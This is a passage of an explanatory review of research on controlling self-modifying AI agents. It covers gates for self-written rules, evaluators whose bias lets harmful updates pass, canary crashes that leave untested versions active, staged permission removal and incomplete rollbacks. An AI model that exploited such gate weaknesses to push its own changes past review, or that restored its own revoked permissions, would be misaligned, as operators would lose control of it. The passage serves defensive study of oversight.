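of the time. The 2% is invented, but it shows how several comparisons can turn a little noise into many rejections. There is an error in the other direction as well. With at most two protected sessions, the gate must miss much of the damage that rules do elsewhere.

Agents with the system had a higher average task score in all 16 pairs, but in 14 of them chance could explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't show that the gate helped, because the other agents wrote no rules. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an agent that keeps the same kind of rules without checking them first. With the system, the experiment cost 1.72 times as much and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

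Where replay was impossible, the gate used a weaker test. It checked whether the original failure became less common over the next three sessions, with no protected sessions to compare. The gate used only this test on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and rejected nothing.

Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. With one model on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Over the same period, the agent went from scoring 0.017 above the unmodified version to 0.016 below it. Perhaps the rules conflicted, or there were too many for the agent to use well. The system replays all its stored cases to catch such declines, but it checks for drops of at least 0.05 in single cases, and this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. An agent can therefore get worse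 without any single change that a rollback could target, and its operators would have to restore an entire earlier set of rules.

### When the evaluator is too generous

Every gate depends on the evaluator that scores the changes. During development, Tayebati and colleagues' automated judges wrongly marked agents down for using the system's own tools, until the group corrected the judges' instructions. An evaluator that scores bad changes too highly is more dangerous, because the gate then lets them through.

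*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* examines this error with a computer simulation that involves no agents. The simulation draws random scores for imaginary updates whose true effects are known, and counts how often each of two rules adopts a harmful update.

In each simulated campaign, ten updates arrive one after another. Each is equally likely to be beneficial, with a true effect of +0.25, or harmful, with a true effect of −0.10. The gate is supposed to adopt only updates that improve performance by at least 0.05. In the worst condition, the evaluator overstates every update's effect by 0.25, so a harmful update seems to improve performance by 0.15.

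The naive rule subtracts a margin for sampling error and then trusts the evaluator. The calibrated rule first estimates how generous the evaluator is. It takes a second, independent sample and scores it with both the ordinary evaluator and a reference method, such as a careful human review. It adopts an update if

$$\bar d-h_E-(\bar w+h_b)\ge 0.05,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average improvement according to the evaluator, $\bar w$ is the average amount by which the evaluator exceeds the reference, and $h_E$ and $h_b$ are margins for sampling error. The naive rule leaves out the part in brackets.

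With 20,000 observations in each sample and two tests per update, the margins for the first update come to about 0.02 and 0.04. Typical results would then be:

| | Harmful update | Beneficial update |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| Effect according to the evaluator | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Naive rule, after subtracting 0.02 | +0.13, so adopt | +0.48, so adopt |
| Calibrated rule, after also subtracting 0.25 and 0.04 | −0.17, so reject | +0.18, so adopt |

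The naive rule adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The other three probably had no harmful updates to adopt, since ten fair coin tosses all come up heads about once in 1,024 attempts. The calibrated rule adopted no harmful update in any campaign.

The result depends on the size of the bias. When the evaluator added only 0.10, a harmful update appeared to have no effect, and the naive rule also rejected it. The result therefore shows that uncalibrated gates can fail almost every time if the bias is large enough to lift harmful updates over the threshold, not that they usually fail.

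The calibrated rule works only if its second sample is representative. In another simulation, the evaluator added 0.25 during the real test but only 0.05 during calibration. After correction, a harmful update still seemed to improve performance by 0.10, and the rule adopted at least one harmful update in each of the 3,000 campaigns. This could happen to a real agent if, for example, a new version's confident style impresses the evaluator on difficult tasks but the calibration sample contains only easy ones.

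The method also assumes that the update stays fixed during the test, that the observations are independent, and that the reference method measures the right thing. Successive tasks in one conversation would not be independent, because an early mistake can affect every later task.

The number of observations needed is probably the biggest obstacle. With 5,000 observations per sample, the calibrated rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial updates. Reliably accepting an update whose true effect is 0.10 above the threshold can take 84,564 observations for each test, according to the paper's calculations. The hundredth update needs 231,929, because the method divides one fixed allowance for error among all future updates. The gate that Tayebati and colleagues tested on real agents replayed at most five sessions. A practical gate will have to accept weaker evidence than the theory requires,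 which makes a working fallback more important.

One part of the method is easier to adopt. It compares each updated agent's protected abilities with those of a fixed earlier version, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed, as they could if the baseline moved with each update. If the operators replace that earlier version, they must test the replacement against it, and the permitted losses add up. With a tolerance of 0.02 for the latest update and for each of five replacements, the agent can be at most 0.12 worse than the original on any tested ability.

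### A crash in the middle of a trial

*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if the software managing a trial fails before the trial ends. The agent, a robot arm controlled by a language model, operated in a simulated workshop. The software could replace one of the arm's skills, such as grasping, with a new version. An operator requested the upgrade, so the agent was not quite revising itself, but a change requested by an agent could fail in the same way.

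The software keeps two lists. One records the active version of each skill, and the other records a provisional version while a canary is running. If the canary goes well, the provisional version moves to the active list. If it goes badly, the software deletes the provisional entry and the arm goes back to the old skill.

The danger is a crash between those two steps. Suppose version 1.1 of the grasping skill is on trial, and the code that measures its performance divides by zero. A simple program would mark the trial as failed and stop. The provisional entry would still be in place, so the arm would keep using version 1.1 after the trial had ended. Nothing would be measuring its performance, and anyone reading the trial record would think the software had handled the failure.

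The group caused this error in 50 trials. A guard that deletes the provisional entry before reporting the error restored the old version in all 50. Without the guard, the provisional version stayed active in all 50, even though the change had been marked as failed.

The 50 runs were close to repeats of four cases, because the error was always a division by zero in the same component, at one of four points in the trial. The guard is part of the program it protects, so it can respond to an error that the program catches, but it can't run if the operating system kills the program or the power fails. The software keeps its record of current trials only in memory, so a restart erases it. Qin and colleagues chose this deliberately and regard a restart during a short trial as a tolerable exception. For an unattended agent, it would be safer to keep the record on disk and have a supervisor outside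 the program.

The main aim was to keep the robot's identity constant during upgrades. The software calculates a hash from the robot's policies, settings and skill names, but not the version numbers. The hash stayed the same through 100 canary trials. Including the version numbers produced three different hashes in every trial.

A stable identity would help an agent whose credentials depend on its configuration, because the agent wouldn't need a new authorization for every upgrade or rollback. But the hash alone then couldn't confirm a rollback, since it is the same for the old version, the new one and a provisional version left active by mistake. An outside observer would also have to check the version number or test what the skill does.

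### Upgrades, rollbacks and reduced permissions

A paper from an overlapping group tested a longer series of checks. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, upgraded the skills of a simulated robot over six rounds and repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds. The part of the agent that plans and gives orders stayed the same. One set of robots switched to each new version at once, and another set first put it through four checks:

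- whether the rest of the system can still call the skill
- whether the existing safety rules cover everything it can do
- whether its behaviour has changed for the worse
- whether the robot can still recover if it fails

Unusually, the last check tests whether the old version will still load, whether the substitutes for a failed skill still work, and whether the monitor can still detect known kinds of failure. A version that performs well but is hard to undo can therefore be given only a restricted trial or sent to a person for review.

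Versions that pass run in a sandbox and then in *shadow deployment*, where the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one but can't move the robot. OpenClaw's canary similarly runs without its chat connections. Shadow deployment exposed 40% of the faults in new versions that the sandbox alone had missed.

Robots that upgraded immediately completed 72.9% of their tasks, compared with 67.4% for those that used the checks. But by the last round, 60% of the immediate upgrades were unsafe, while the checked robots activated no unsafe version in any round. This result is weaker evidence for the checks than it seems, because the faulty versions included ones with broken interfaces, excessive permissions, unsafe behaviour and poor recovery, which are the four problems the checks look for. Faults outside those categories would be a harder test.

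Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where a new version passed the earlier checks but got worse after activation. This is the most important result for fallback. About one rollback in five failed, even though the simulation's designers had planned for rollback from the start. The success rate shouldn't be applied directly to other agents, but it is a good reason to have a known-safe state in case restoring the old version doesn't work.

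Qin and colleagues also describe responses short of a full rollback. If the monitor detects a problem, the system can restrict the new version, ask a person to decide, or demote it. A demoted version may return to shadow deployment or keep working only where it can do less harm. For example, a gripping skill that sometimes squeezes too hard could still run in simulation but not next to people.

A coding agent could lose its permissions in a similar order. After one failed check it might lose the right to publish code, after a second the right to edit it, and after a third everything except the right to read its instructions and send alerts. This partial fallback suits cases where the evidence is unclear, because a false alarm removes one ability rather than all of them.

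The steps have to come in the right order, though. If an early step removes the permission to download a repair, the agent may never recover, and if it removes the permission to send alerts, the operators may not learn why. The agent also shouldn't be able to restore its own permissions, because the fault that triggered the restriction may have damaged its judgement. And a gradual response is too slow for an agent that can delete a database in one request.

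### What a rollback leaves behind

An agent can be in a different state after a rollback even if the right version is restored, because its behaviour depends on its current conversation as well as its code and instructions. These systems handle the conversation in different ways.

In Tayebati and colleagues' system, the agent reads a rule by copying its text into the conversation. If the gate then rejects the rule, the text may remain there, and the agent could keep following it until the conversation ends. Starting a new conversation would remove the text, but also everything else the agent had learned about the task. The experiment didn't measure how often a rejected rule still affected the agent.

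BoxBox has a different gap, because its kernel can restore an earlier state of the agent after the harness fails but leaves the project's files as they are. If the harness fails at 2:20 pm and the kernel restores the agent's state from 2 pm, the files contain twenty minutes of work that is missing from the restored conversation, so the agent might repeat some of it. The kernel keeps records of the missing period, but the agent has to read them and work out correctly what was already done.

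Recovery from such a failure also starts a new terminal, which loses any settings that existed only in the old one. Programs often keep access tokens in these temporary settings, and an agent that did so would have a working harness after recovery but no token.

One revision in the BoxBox experiment handles part of this problem well. The terminal had closed during a long build, and the original harness stopped with an error before its recovery routine could run. The revised harness opens a new terminal but doesn't repeat any command that might already have finished, because a second run could duplicate its effects. The agent must then check the current state of the files before it continues. This is slower than repeating the command, but safer when the command isn't idempotent.

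Restoring the conversation, files and running programs from one snapshot would prevent these mismatches, but it would also discard any good work done since the snapshot.

### The untested case: a lost token or a cut channel

The experiments show little about how an agent would cope if a change removed its own access, which is the central failure in this subject. BoxBox comes closest, because a bad harness could cut the agent off from its model, but the kernel keeps running and keeps its records. In the ICAN-Deploy crash test, the program that failed could still undo the change and log the rollback. The gate for self-written rules never alters the agent's connections.

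A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to build. An agent would replace its own token on a test service, and the researchers would introduce a fault at a random step, such as a missing permission, a lost reply or a killed process. Some agents would have an outside supervisor and a separate alert channel, and others would have neither. The researchers would record whether the agent regained access, how long that took, and whether the operators received a true report. They should record task completion separately, since an agent could finish its work on the old token and still be locked out the next day.

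The number of runs would need to be fairly large. If none of 50 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. The faults also have to vary, because 300 repeats of one fault give little information about any other.
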